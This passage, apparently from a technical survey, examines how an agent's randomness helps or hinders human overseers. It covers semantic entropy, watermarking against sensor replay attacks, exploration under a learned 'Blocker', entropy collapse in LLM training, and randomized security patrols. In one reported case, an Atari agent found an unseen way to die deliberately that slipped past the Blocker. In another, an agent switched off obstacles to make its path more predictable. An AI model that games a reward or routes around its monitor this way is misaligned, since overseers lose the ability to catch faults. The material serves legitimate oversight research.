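Even when a policy is deterministic, its logs may still show something about the alternatives if there is randomness elsewhere. Tanaka and colleagues use the fact that people click unpredictably on items in a fixed list. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases close to the point where a deterministic rule switches from one action to another. If a robot takes the west corridor only when its battery is below 30%, trips at 29% and 31% are nearly alike except for the corridor, so comparing them shows the corridor's effect, but only for batteries near 30%.

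A little randomness may not be enough. In the hospital example, the estimate for a robot that always goes west would have a standard error of 9 percentage points, because it depends on about 100 trips with a weight of 10 each. If the old robot had gone west only 1% of the time, the standard error would be 30 points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

More randomness isn't always better either. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated the evaluation of a policy that used only the ten best of 10,000 recommendations. Logs from a system that chose at random among the ten that looked best were as informative after 1,000 observations as logs from a completely random system after 100,000. Randomness is useful among the actions that a plausible new policy would take, and these are often acceptable actions. When the designers know nothing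 about the new policy or about which actions work well, giving every action an equal chance is the safest plan.

The method is much harder to apply to language-model agents. The weight for a whole response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If a new model is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 200-token response, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and that one response can outweigh the rest of the log. *OTROPE* (2026) describes such ratios as highly unstable for long outputs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the probabilities needed for these ratios are also often missing. Both papers propose ways around the weights, but these rely on learned models or other approximations that an overseer would have to trust.

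### Sampling to expose uncertainty

Repeated sampling can show an overseer that a model is unsure of an answer. Counting different wordings doesn't work, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested widely in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, groups the answers by meaning first:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. Suppose an overseer asks ten times when a patient's next dose is due and gets ten different sentences. If they all mean 3 p.m., the entropy of the wording is 3.3 bits but the semantic entropy is zero. If five mean 3 p.m. and five mean 4 p.m., the semantic entropy is 1 bit, and somebody should check the chart.

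Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. Semantic entropy has since become a common baseline for newer methods, some of which try to avoid generating many answers by estimating it from the model's internal activity during a single one.

Semantic entropy is a useful warning of possible errors, but a low value doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, and the experiments on repeated agent runs show that this is common. High semantic entropy can also be harmless, for example when an agent suggests a different good restaurant each time.

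An overseer can use this method even if the agent doesn't act randomly. The software can sample ten answers for the check and then act on the most common one. Similarly, STAC samples a batch of plans for a robot, which follows only one of them. Setting the temperature to zero everywhere, including in the check, would remove the warning without reducing the model's uncertainty.

### A known signal in a control system

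In 2009, the engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding randomness to a machine's commands to expose false sensor readings. They were concerned about an attacker who records a plant's sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back to the operators while damaging the plant. The replayed readings look normal because they were genuine when recorded. Mo and Sinopoli showed that in some systems, a standard fault detector would go off no more often during such an attack than it does when nothing is wrong.

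Their remedy, now called physical watermarking, adds a small random signal to each command:

command = best command + random nudge.

The controller has the value of each nudge and can check whether the sensors respond to it. A recording contains responses to old nudges, which won't match the new ones. The nudges have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew them could fake the right response. The same check can catch an accidental fault, such as a logging program that keeps sending yesterday's data.

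Suppose the hospital robot's speed naturally fluctuates around its target with a standard deviation of 1 cm/s, and an accurate sensor reports it. Without nudges, a recording of an earlier trip at the same target speed would have the same distribution as live data, so no detector could tell them apart. With random nudges as large as the natural fluctuations, each replayed reading gives an average of 0.65 nats of evidence that it is a replay. If the detector is allowed one false alarm per 10,000 readings, detection takes about 14 readings, or about 67 if the nudges are half as large.

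The nudges make control less accurate. Nudges as large as the natural fluctuations double the average squared error in the robot's speed, and nudges half as large raise it by 25%. Mo and Sinopoli found the same pattern in more general systems, where the loss of performance is proportional to the variance of the added signal. A plant that uses this method runs less accurately all the time to detect an attack that may never come, so its operators have to decide how long they could tolerate an undetected attack.

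Watermarking doesn't make the machine harder for its operators to oversee, because they can subtract the nudges they know about. An observer without access to the nudges, such as a technician, would see only that the robot's speed varied more than necessary.

### What replay leaves out

A successful replay shows that the declared program produced the recorded decision from the recorded inputs, but not that the program is a good one. For example, a robot whose designers gave it the wrong ward as its goal would pass every check against its seed. Kroll and colleagues aim for procedural regularity, meaning that the same announced rules apply to everyone, and they stress that it doesn't make the rules good policy. Qin and colleagues similarly note that an inference system can be deterministic and still compute the wrong outputs.

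If a robot's dead sensor always reports a clear corridor, a replay using the recorded reading will exactly reproduce the decision that led to a collision. The replay won't reveal that the sensor failed, so the overseer needs separate evidence about the corridor, such as camera footage.

Exact replay also requires every input that affected the decision. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a program that reads from a database whose records keep changing. Similarly, a language-model agent might read a web page on Monday that changes by Tuesday, so a rerun could turn out differently even with the same seed and reproducible arithmetic. The operator can solve this by recording each page and tool result and giving the agent those records during the replay. This works only while the agent repeats its original actions. If an engineer changes the agent to see whether it would now behave better,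 the changed agent may open a page that nobody saved.

The software and hardware also have to stay the same. Zhao and colleagues promise identical outputs only with the same hardware, numerical precision and versions of the low-level software. An operator investigating an accident a year later may therefore have to keep an old model and a machine that can run it. Even then, the operator can only recompute the robot's decisions, not rerun the accident with the same people in the corridor.

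## What exploration costs the overseer, and what removing it costs the agent

While an agent is exploring, its overseer has to watch a policy that is random and changing. Designers can often remove the randomness when training ends, but some agents never stop learning, and an agent that stops exploring too early may end up with a mediocre policy.

### Two ways to explore

An ε-greedy agent with n possible actions chooses each action with probability

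π(a | s) = 1 − ε + ε/n for the best action it knows, and ε/n for each of the others.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the video game Space Invaders. They held ε at 1 for the first 25,000 steps, lowered it linearly until it reached 0.01 at step 1,250,000, and kept it there for the second half of training.

Suppose a delivery robot with four actions follows the same schedule, and a fault makes it turn towards a staircase 30% of the time when it should go elsewhere. The delays below come from Lorden's formula with one false alarm per 10,000 actions, except in the last row, where the overseer waits for the first such turn.

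| ε | When the schedule reaches it | How often the healthy robot turns towards the staircase | Approximate delay (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 25% | 1,440 |
| 0.5 | step 640,000 | 12.5% | 87 |
| 0.2 | step 1,010,000 | 5% | 28 |
| 0.01 | step 1,250,000 | 0.25% | 8 |
| 0 | never | 0% | 3 |

Exploration makes the overseer's job much harder early in training but only slightly harder at the end. The overseer has to know the current value of ε, however. An overseer who learned the baseline at step 640,000 and still used it at the end of training would expect 50 times too many turns towards the staircase, and so could miss a fault that made those turns ten times as common as they should be.

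The ε-greedy scheme also takes no account of how bad an action looks, so the robot tries the staircase as often as a harmless detour. Entropy-regularized learning avoids this by paying the agent a bonus for being uncertain. The agent maximizes the expected total of

r + α H(π(· | s)),

where r is the reward at each step, H is the entropy of its next action (in nats) and α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy under this objective is

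π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and continuing well, including later bonuses. Suppose α is 0.5 and there are two corridors. If east is worth 1 more than west, the robot goes east 88% of the time. If the staircase is worth 10 less than east, the robot tries it about once in 500 million choices.

This protects the robot only if it already knows that the staircase is dangerous. Otherwise, someone else has to prevent its first fall. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its environment learns to avoid a catastrophic action only by trying it or something like it.

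### Switching the randomness off

An agent that needs randomness to learn a policy may not need it to follow that policy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a finite Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy. After training, a designer can have the agent take its most probable action or, for continuous actions such as motor forces, the mean of its action distribution.

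Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained agents to control three simulated walking robots, then compared sampling each agent's actions with always taking its mean action. They trained ten agents per robot with a standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization). Taking the mean action raised the average reward by 23–28% and made the robots' movements easier for a learned model to predict. Results varied widely between runs, but the direction was the same for all three robots. For these agents, removing the randomness after training helped both the overseer and the designer.

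The switch is less attractive when the environment keeps changing, because the agent still needs to explore. A robot that makes 20 trips a day and goes west on 1% of them will check the west corridor about every five days. Engineers can also use its log to evaluate other policies. The hospital could make the robot easier to oversee by having it explore only at announced times, so that a trip west at any other time would still be informative.

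Removing randomness can hurt an agent that observes only part of its environment, even if the environment never changes. Suppose a robot must reach a pharmacy in the middle of a corridor. It starts in one of two identical alcoves, one at each end, and doesn't know which. A wrong turn bumps it into the wall. If it has no memory and always turns right, it will reach the pharmacy from the left alcove but stay stuck in the right one. A robot that tosses a coin before each turn gets out after two tries on average. A robot that remembers its last attempt can alternate directions, which takes at most two tries and needs no randomness. In cases like this, designers can replace random behavior with better sensors or memory.

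### Blocking an exploring agent's mistakes

*Trial without Error* measured how much human labor it takes to let an agent explore without ever causing a catastrophe. The experiments are old and used Atari games, but the paper's method of counting labor is still useful.

Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe for each of three games, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. A person watched every frame for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It took over for the next 12–24 hours, with the game at full speed.

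Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The overseers didn't need to decide whether an action was a random draw or a fault. They judged it by where it would lead, so the agent's randomness did not make an individual decision any harder. They also had favorable conditions, since the researchers themselves did the watching and chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. The main cost was time, which the paper calculates as

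C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If it had started out that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

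Exploration takes up the overseer's attention but also produces examples of what to block. An overseer intervenes less often with a careful agent but learns much less from each hour. In a larger game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach every place where it could walk off a ledge, and the researchers estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

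Exploration can also expose gaps in the overseer's defenses. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way by waiting in the top corner of the screen, which looked unlike the Blocker's training scenes. Correcting mistakes in the training labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An overseer who had stopped checking because the early results were good would have missed the problem.

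It would be natural to blame the remaining risk on random actions. The researchers checked this in Pong by counting how often the agent attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game:

| | Samples its actions | Takes its most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 12 per 1,000 episodes | 79 per 1,000 episodes |
| Learning switched off | 3 per 1,000 episodes | 0 |

Making the policy deterministic helped only after learning had stopped. While the agent was still learning, it periodically forgot how bad the catastrophe was, and the probability it gave to the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. A deterministic agent may do worse during such a lapse because it takes the catastrophic action every time if that action ranks highest. The result comes from only one game and a small network, but it is direct evidence that a changing policy can be a bigger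 problem for an overseer than a random one.

Robotics researchers have since tried to reduce the labor. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews methods in which the robot asks for help when a situation looks new or risky, and methods that treat the start of a human intervention as a negative reward. It finds that most systems still leave the operator to monitor the robot, choose when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's own system gives these jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy, and a human can still take over as a fallback.

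This could save a lot of time, but the operator must now notice when the second agent has failed to intervene, which resembles the task that people did badly in the flight-simulator experiments. Because both agents are learning, the operator has no stable baseline for either.

### Language models that stop exploring too early

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often have the opposite problem. In a common method for mathematics and programming, a model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models this way in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Unless the researchers intervened, the average entropy of the next token fell sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero. On average,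 the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance.

They found that a simple curve fitted the relationship between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Once the entropy has run out, accuracy can't rise above b − a. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, for example, a model would score 43% with 0.3 nats of entropy left, and at most 50% with none.

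The entropy falls because training mostly reinforces what the model already tends to do. Suppose a model chooses approach A 80% of the time and approach B 20% of the time, which gives 0.72 bits of entropy. If A succeeds and training raises its share to 90%, entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If B succeeds and its share rises to 30%, entropy increases to 0.88 bits. The models in the study were usually right when they were confident, so the updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it.

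This can bring learning to a halt. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If all the answers in a group are alike, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from them. *STARE* (2026) describes this loss of variety and notes that raising the sampling temperature only delays it. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including reusing old samples and premature confidence at a few important decision points.

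Some of the loss is an unintended effect of computer arithmetic. Training software usually limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Petrenko and colleagues showed that storing the model's outputs in a common 16-bit format makes the ratio of new to old probability appear too high on average. The limit therefore stops increases too soon and decreases too late, which makes it harder for unlikely tokens to become more likely. Correcting numerical problems alone was enough to achieve state-of-the-art results on AppWorld, a test of agents that use software tools.

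To counter the collapse, Cui and colleagues restrained updates to the tokens that contribute most to it. One version of their method, KL-Cov, penalizes large changes to those tokens. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in a training library's documentation, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher than under ordinary GRPO when GRPO's had leveled off. Average scores on seven mathematics tests rose by 2.0 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

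More entropy doesn't always help, though. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that mathematical reasoning suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large, since a very random model rarely produces an answer worth learning from. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which minimizing entropy improved performance, and questions whether entropy causes performance at all. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a run in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated. It also reports that Clip-Cov, the other version of the remedy, slows entropy collapse but doesn't always prevent it.

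*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe entropy collapse went with worse calibration, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. That is a drawback for an overseer, who might otherwise welcome the similar answers a model with little entropy gives each time.

A fall in average entropy also doesn't show what kind of variety the model has lost. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the model may have stopped making certain errors, dropped redundant wording or lost correct ways of solving the problem. Fewer errors are good for everyone, and the loss of redundant wording hardly matters, but losing correct methods leaves the model with fewer alternatives when its usual one fails.

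Token entropy may also be a poor measure of how an agent's behavior looks from outside. *ENVS* (2026) came closer to measuring what an overseer sees by sampling eight actions from a computer-using agent in each of 54 situations and computing the entropy of the action's type and screen position. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (May 2026) reports that during training, entropy usually collapses and stays low in models that answer in a single turn, but can erupt repeatedly in tool-using agents. A baseline taken between eruptions would soon be out of date.

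Petrenko and colleagues found that models that kept more entropy throughout training performed better, but that differences in entropy only in the final steps hardly affected performance. Developers might therefore preserve entropy for most of training and reduce it just before deployment. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes a way to schedule entropy as developers would the learning rate. However, models that kept their entropy also remained easier to train on new tasks, so a developer who expects to train a model further may want to keep a more random copy and deploy a less random one.

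### Rewarding an agent for being predictable

A designer can also make predictability part of what the agent learns. Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), the method that Jarne Ornia and colleagues developed around the entropy rate, trains an agent to maximize

total discounted reward − k × entropy rate.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less, and k sets how much reward the agent should give up to be more predictable. Suppose the hospital's west corridor, where a fire door is shut at random, earns the robot 0.1 more reward per trip than the east corridor but adds 1 bit of uncertainty. If we count both reward and uncertainty per trip, the robot should go west when k is below 0.1 and east when it is above.

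The entropy rate is the average, over the states the agent visits, of a local entropy:

l(s) = −Σ P_π(s′ | s) log P_π(s′ | s),

where P_π(s′ | s) is the probability that the agent's next state is s′. This is awkward to use as a reward because it depends on the whole policy, so it changes whenever the agent learns something. PARL replaces it with a surrogate that depends only on the state and the action taken:

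surrogate(s, a) = −Σ P(s′ | s, a) log P(s′ | s, a).

For the 90/10 robot at the junction, the surrogate counts the uncertainty from the fire door but not from the robot's own choice.

The main theorem shows that minimizing the surrogate can still minimize the true entropy rate. The average surrogate is never larger than the true rate, and the two are equal for a deterministic policy. A standard result guarantees that some deterministic policy, π*, has the lowest possible surrogate. For any other policy π, therefore,

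true(π*) = surrogate(π*) ≤ surrogate(π) ≤ true(π).

So some deterministic policy achieves the minimum entropy rate, and designers can use the surrogate to look for it. In the hospital, that policy is "always east".

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will make the agent deterministic. If the hospital removes the fire door, the surrogate is zero whichever corridor the robot takes, so a robot that chooses by coin toss gets no penalty even though its true entropy is 1 bit. The researchers see this as an advantage because the penalty doesn't directly discourage exploration. But an overseer who wants a steady policy would still need the designer to switch to the most probable or mean action after training.

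The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate them. Each round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. The agent acts for a while and stores what happened.
2. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. The algorithm estimates the surrogate from the logarithm of the network's squared prediction error.
4. It updates its estimates of future reward and future entropy.
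5. It adjusts the policy to increase reward minus k times entropy.

The researchers proved that a small error in the learned model causes only a small error in the estimated entropy. In practice, they assumed that the next state follows a bell curve, which they acknowledge may be inadequate when several outcomes are likely, as at the parked bed.

The tests used two simulated driving tasks. The entropy rates are negative because the states are continuous, but a lower rate still means more predictable behavior.

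| Task and agent | Reward | Steps per episode | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, PPO | 18.9 | 24.4 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Highway, k = 0.1 | 21.1 | 28.6 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Highway, k = 0.5 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| Highway, k = 1 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 5.05 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout, PPO | 29.3 | 32.9 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| Roundabout, k = 0.1 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
| Roundabout, k = 0.5 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
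| Roundabout, k = 1 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 3.79 | −2.21 |

On the highway, greater predictability does not seem to have hurt performance. At k = 0.5, the entropy rate fell by 0.63, meaning the model's typical squared error almost halved, and the total reward rose. The cars became more predictable by slowing down and no longer overtaking. They earned about 8% less reward per step but kept going for longer.

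At the roundabout, the same setting cut the reward by 39%, and k = 1 cut it by 42%. Other traffic made the roundabout hard to predict, so the cars drove through it at a constant high speed to spend less time there. Their episodes were also about 30% shorter, which could reflect quicker crossings, more collisions or both. The results varied a lot between episodes, but they show that a more predictable agent isn't necessarily more cautious, and an overseer would probably prefer the slower, less predictable car.

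Two smaller tasks show how agents can make their surroundings more predictable. In one, the agent could avoid a slippery area where it had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction, and it learned to go around. In the other, it could switch off moving obstacles by giving up 5% of its reward, and it learned to do so every time. Both behaviors are sensible in a simulation. In a hospital, the moving obstacles would be people, so designers would have to restrict the ways a robot could make its path more predictable.

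The results for walking robots support the distinction between determinism and predictability. On a simulated running robot, an algorithm that always learns a deterministic policy earned about as much reward as PARL but had an entropy rate of 3.84, compared with PARL's −0.02. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the true entropy rate would be zero because these simulations are themselves deterministic. The reported figure is the learned model's prediction error, which is larger for complicated movements. PARL made the robots move more simply, which sometimes also increased their reward, perhaps because ordinary training had led to needlessly complex movements.

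A learned model may not represent a human overseer well. It predicts one step ahead and receives the action the agent has just chosen as input, whereas a driver in the next lane has to guess whether the car is about to overtake. People might well find a slow car that stays in its lane easier to predict, but the experiments didn't test whether people could predict anything or spot a fault.

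## When unpredictability makes an agent more robust

Designers sometimes keep an agent's randomness after training because they expect it to make the agent robust, meaning that the agent can still do its job when an opponent watches it and plans around it, or when conditions change in ways not aimed at it, such as a heavier load or a new obstacle. Against an opponent, the agent has to stay unpredictable for as long as the opponent is watching. Against changed conditions, much of the benefit seems to come from how the agent trained, and it can remain after designers switch the randomness off. The experiments below show what an agent would lose by being predictable, but they don't show what its overseer would gain, because none of them had an overseer looking for faults.

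### A patrol with two gates

Suppose the hospital robot guards the building at night. One gate leads to the pharmacy, where a thief could take $3,000 worth of drugs, and the other leads to a storeroom with $1,000 worth of equipment. The robot can guard only one gate each night, and a thief who meets it leaves with nothing. The thief has watched for weeks and knows the robot's policy, but can't see tonight's random draw.

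| Robot's policy | Thief's average haul at the pharmacy | Thief's average haul at the storeroom | Hospital's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the storeroom | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Guard either gate, with even odds | $1,500 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Always guard the pharmacy | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Guard the pharmacy 75% of the time, at random | $750 | $750 | $750 |

Game theorists call a policy like the one in the last row a mixed strategy. If the robot guards the pharmacy with probability p, the thief can expect 3,000(1 − p) dollars there and 1,000p dollars at the storeroom. These amounts are equal when p is 0.75, so knowing the policy doesn't help the thief choose. Any other value of p makes one gate more attractive.

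The most random policy, with even odds, loses more than always guarding the pharmacy. The right frequencies aren't enough if the schedule is predictable. If the robot guarded the storeroom every fourth night, a thief who had worked out the schedule would wait for that night and take $3,000.

### Randomizing at a limited cost

The hospital can calculate the 75% because it knows what the thief wants. Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006), in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, considered opponents whose aims and abilities are unknown. They assumed the worst about what the opponent knows, namely the agent's whole policy and its current situation. Their agent then solves

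maximize Σ (expected visits to s) × H(π(· | s)), subject to expected reward ≥ a chosen minimum,

where the sum runs over the states s. One of their faster methods blends the plan that earns the most with a completely random one. If the best plan earns 100, the random one earns 40 and the designer will accept 85, the blend is 25% random.

They tested their methods on ten simulated problems in which a drone watches over a region. The plan with the highest reward was deterministic. Average entropy, summed over a flight, reached its maximum of 8.89 only when the drone gave up about half of the best possible reward. Randomness reduced the reward more when two drones had to act together without communicating, because each could spoil the other's plan. In those problems, a pair that kept 90% of the best reward had an entropy of 1.06, compared with 3.62 for a pair that kept 50%.

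Designers can also require randomness only in states an opponent might exploit. The hospital robot could randomize its night patrol but follow fixed delivery routes by day, so daytime staff would not have to deal with extra variation.

*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes software that Los Angeles International Airport adopted in August 2007 to randomize checkpoints on its access roads and dog patrols in its terminals. The police couldn't cover every road and terminal all the time, and Pita and colleagues point out that attackers can observe and exploit patterns in partial coverage. The software treats the problem as a game like the one with two gates, in which the defender commits to a mixed strategy and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. It also allows for several types of attacker. *Coordinating randomized policies for increasing security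 of agent systems* (2009) recommends this game-based approach when the defender has partial information about the attacker, and maximizing entropy when the defender has none.

Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reports that the randomized checkpoints and patrols had turned up three firearms and three cars carrying drugs by January 2008. An airport police chief called the six-month trial very successful, according to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where researchers developed the software. These finds don't show that a fixed schedule would have done worse. The absence of attacks is even weaker evidence, since attacks on airports are rare anyway.

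An opponent who sees part of a random patrol may be able to work out the rest. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem in settings such as wildlife patrols. Suppose a patrol visits two of four gates each night, choosing either the northern pair or the southern pair with equal probability. A thief who sees it at one northern gate knows that both southern gates are unguarded. If the patrol instead chooses among all six possible pairs with equal probability, it still visits each gate half the time, but a thief who sees it at one gate can't tell which of the other three it will also visit.

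This change also makes an overseer's job harder. Under the original policy, a patrol that visits one northern and one southern gate must have gone wrong. The new policy makes every pair of gates normal, so an overseer who doesn't have the schedule can't prove a fault from a single night's patrol.

### Entropy and the number of questions an observer needs

Paruchuri and colleagues measured unpredictability by imagining an opponent who asks yes-or-no questions about the agent's next action, starting with the most likely one. If four directions are equally likely, the opponent needs 2.25 questions on average:

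0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25.

The last two terms are the same because the third question settles the direction whether the answer is yes or no. If one direction has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the average falls to 1.5 questions. In the drone problems, policies with an entropy of 8 required about nine questions over a flight. An opponent with an inaccurate copy of the policy needed at least as many.

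Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, applied the same measure to an agent's whole path. They define the entropy of a path as

Σ (expected visits to s) × (entropy of the next state from s).

Choosing evenly at every step doesn't always maximize the entropy of an agent's path. Suppose a robot can turn right to an exit or left to a second fork. If it chooses evenly at each fork, it takes the three possible paths with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. If it instead turns left two-thirds of the time at the first fork and chooses evenly at the second, all three paths are equally likely and the entropy is 1.58 bits.

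The researchers gave a simulated agent five increasingly restrictive tasks on a grid. The first was to reach a target without entering forbidden cells. Each later task added a cell to visit on the way, so the fifth required the agent to pass through four cells in order. The expected time limit was always 33 steps, the minimum needed to complete the hardest task. As the tasks became more restrictive, the entropy of the path and the number of questions fell. The number of questions fell most sharply for the last two tasks, which forced the agent onto an S-shaped path with little time for detours. An overseer who wants a more predictable agent can therefore ask for intermediate checkpoints or a tighter deadline, without changing how the agent randomizes.

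In a separate problem with 200 randomly connected states, an agent could complete its task at most 75% of the time. It became harder to predict as Savas and colleagues lowered the required success rate. At a required rate of 50%, an observer needed about twice as many questions as for an agent using one of Paruchuri and colleagues' faster methods. Savas and colleagues' agent had an advantage because it also used randomness in the environment. That randomness limits what an overseer can predict from the agent's seed, which reveals which way the robot will turn but not whether a fire door will be shut when it arrives.

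### Conditions that change

Randomness can help an agent even when no opponent is studying its habits, a case that the argument from the patrol game doesn't obviously cover. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They studied maximum-entropy learning, the entropy-regularized training that rewards an agent for keeping its next action uncertain. In one of their simulations, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then added an obstacle. An agent with ordinary training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

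Their first theorem is that, for any policy, the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's reward under the worst reward change in a certain set. Suppose the east corridor is worth 2 to the hospital robot and the west corridor is worth 1. The set contains every change for which the average of exp(d) over the two corridors is at most 1, where d is the drop in a corridor's value. One corridor can then become worse only if the other becomes better.

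| Policy | Reward before the change | Reward after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| Always east | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| East 73%, west 27% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Even odds | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The middle row is the policy that maximum-entropy learning would choose if the entropy bonus had a weight of 1. It gives up 0.27 in normal conditions to gain 0.31 in the worst case. The "worst change" is the one that is worst for that particular policy, as if someone had studied the robot before choosing the change. The mathematics is the same as in the patrol game, with the environment as the thief. A designer who expects ordinary accidents rather than sabotage has less reason to make this trade.

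The second theorem covers changes in how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and its assumptions are more demanding. Rewards must be positive, and the uncertainty about the next state must be finite. The agent also has to train on a "pessimistic" version of the reward,

(1/T) log r + H(next state | state, action),

where T is the number of steps in an episode. The theorem then guarantees a minimum reward under a range of altered environments, and this range grows with the policy's entropy. Eysenbach and Levine stress that maximum-entropy learning isn't robust with respect to the reward it actually trains on, and that robustness requires a fairly large entropy bonus. Calculating the pessimistic reward can also require a good model of the environment.

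The entropy term in that reward encourages the agent to go where the outcome is hard to predict. PARL, the predictability method of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, penalizes the agent for the same quantity. A designer who followed the theorem exactly would therefore push a robot towards the corridor with the random fire door, while PARL would push it away. If the environment is equally random everywhere, the term is constant and the conflict disappears.

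In experiments, the benefits were clear but limited. After agents learned to insert a peg into a hole, the researchers moved the hole in the most damaging direction. Both the ordinary and the maximum-entropy agent succeeded nearly every time after small shifts. Only the maximum-entropy agent did after shifts of 1.5 or 2 cm, and neither did after larger shifts. In a puck-pushing task, the researchers knocked the puck aside partway through, and only agents trained with the largest entropy bonus could cope with the harder knocks.

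Adding noise to a deterministic agent didn't work as well. In a navigation task, the noise helped the agent get around a new obstacle but also sent it into areas with heavy penalties. The maximum-entropy agent acted almost deterministically near those areas and varied its path more once it was past them. An overseer would find such an agent easiest to predict in situations where mistakes are most serious.

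### Keeping the benefit without the randomness

Designers often deploy the mode of a trained policy, so the agent always takes its most probable action. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the mode of a maximum-entropy policy is still robust. The paper uses an agent walking near a cliff to explain why it might be. In the open, the agent has four safe moves, so its next action can have an entropy of up to ln 4 = 1.39 nats. At the edge, one move is fatal and the limit is ln 3 = 1.10 nats. An agent that earns a bonus for entropy therefore learns to keep away from the edge, and its most probable path keeps away too.

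Researchers trained agents without noise to balance a pendulum and to control a one-legged hopping robot. They then had each agent always take its policy's most likely action (the mode), and randomly disturbed those actions. Agents trained with a larger entropy bonus withstood stronger disturbances, even though they no longer chose actions at random. This is good evidence that an overseer can use a deterministic agent without losing this kind of robustness, although it comes from two simulated machines and the researchers left a formal proof to future work.

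The more robust agents did worse at their tasks. The pendulum earned more reward by leaning towards an angle it couldn't safely hold. Agents with a larger bonus stayed more upright, so they earned less. The hopping robot moved more slowly, and some agents stood still to collect the reward for not falling over. A large bonus could also make an agent less safe unless the penalty for failure rose with it. If robustness matters, Massiani and colleagues advise against the common practice of shrinking the bonus during training. A designer can follow this advice and still satisfy the overseer by keeping the bonus until training ends and then deploying the mode.

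The mode stays away from known dangers but follows only one route. If a new obstacle blocks that route, the robot won't have the variety of routes that helped Eysenbach and Levine's agent.

### Robustness from using less information

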